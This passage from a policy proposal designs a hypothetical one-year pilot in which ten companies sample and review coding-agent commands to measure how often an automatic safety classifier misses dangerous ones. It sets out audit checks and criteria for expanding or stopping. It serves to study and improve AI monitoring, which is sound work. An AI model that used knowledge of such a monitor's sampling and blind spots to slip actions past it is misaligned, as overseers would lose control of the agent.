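For individual deployers, the steward could publish who belongs, who passed the latest audit and who has left. This would reward honest participation without ranking deployers, which the data may be too weak to support.

### A pilot with ten deployers

A pilot program could begin with the automatic check on a coding agent's commands, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Coding agents already log this check's decisions, and deployers can see much of the harm. Ten companies of different sizes would take part, all using the same agent. The design below and its numbers are hypothetical.

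The pilot would last a year. For the first two months, reviewers at each company would classify the same 50 practice cases and settle their disagreements. They would then collect data for six months, wait another three months for failures that come to light late, and spend the last month on analysis. If the supplier updated the check during the pilot, the steward would report results for the two versions separately.

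Software would count every command. Each month, reviewers at each company would examine 150 of them, chosen at random by software from three groups: 50 that the check had blocked, 50 that it had allowed but a separate screening program had flagged as suspicious, and 50 from the rest. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 12 hours a month.

Over six months, the ten companies would review 9,000 commands. If one in 30 proved dangerous, they would have 300 confirmed cases. With a miss rate of 17%, as in Anthropic's test, the margin of error would be about four percentage points at best, much smaller than the margin in that test, which had 52 cases.

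The steward would check the data in three ways:

- It would compare each company's total number of commands with the supplier's billing records.
- It would plant 50 harmless test cases at each company to measure how many failures the company notices.
- It would reread 100 of each company's reviewed records, chosen at random, and leave the company out of the pooled results if it disagreed with more than five of them.

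The third rule uses the same 5% limit as the surgical registry NSQIP. A company with a true disagreement rate of 2% would fail by chance less than 2% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would pass about 6% of the time.

Before collecting any data, the steward and members would agree on what results would justify expanding the registry or stopping it.

| Measure | Expand | Stop |
|---|---|---|
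| Companies with complete data for all six months | Eight or more | Five or fewer |
| Agreement between reviewers at different companies (kappa) | 0.6 or more | Below 0.4 |
| Confirmed dangerous commands | 240 or more | Fewer than 100 |
| Companies that notice at least half of the planted cases | Seven or more | Three or fewer |
| Average staff time per company | Two days a month or less | More than five days a month |
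| Companies that change a setting or procedure because of the results | Three or more | None |

The registry would expand only if it met all six conditions in the middle column, and would stop if it met any condition in the last column. Any other result would allow one more attempt with revised rules. A leak that identified a member's failures would suspend the pilot immediately.

The threshold of 240 dangerous commands is roughly the number each group would need in a later study to detect a halving of the miss rate. The final condition is meant to prevent a registry from collecting excellent data that nobody uses, as seems to have happened at some hospitals. To make the condition harder to meet with a token change, each company would have to record what it changed and which result prompted the change.

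An expanded pilot would include about 30 deployers and compare two versions of the same check, with other safeguards added later. The steward would publish the pooled results whether the pilot expanded or stopped. If it stopped, the steward would also publish the reasons, so that the next organisers would have more to learn from than the cyber repository's planners seem to have left.
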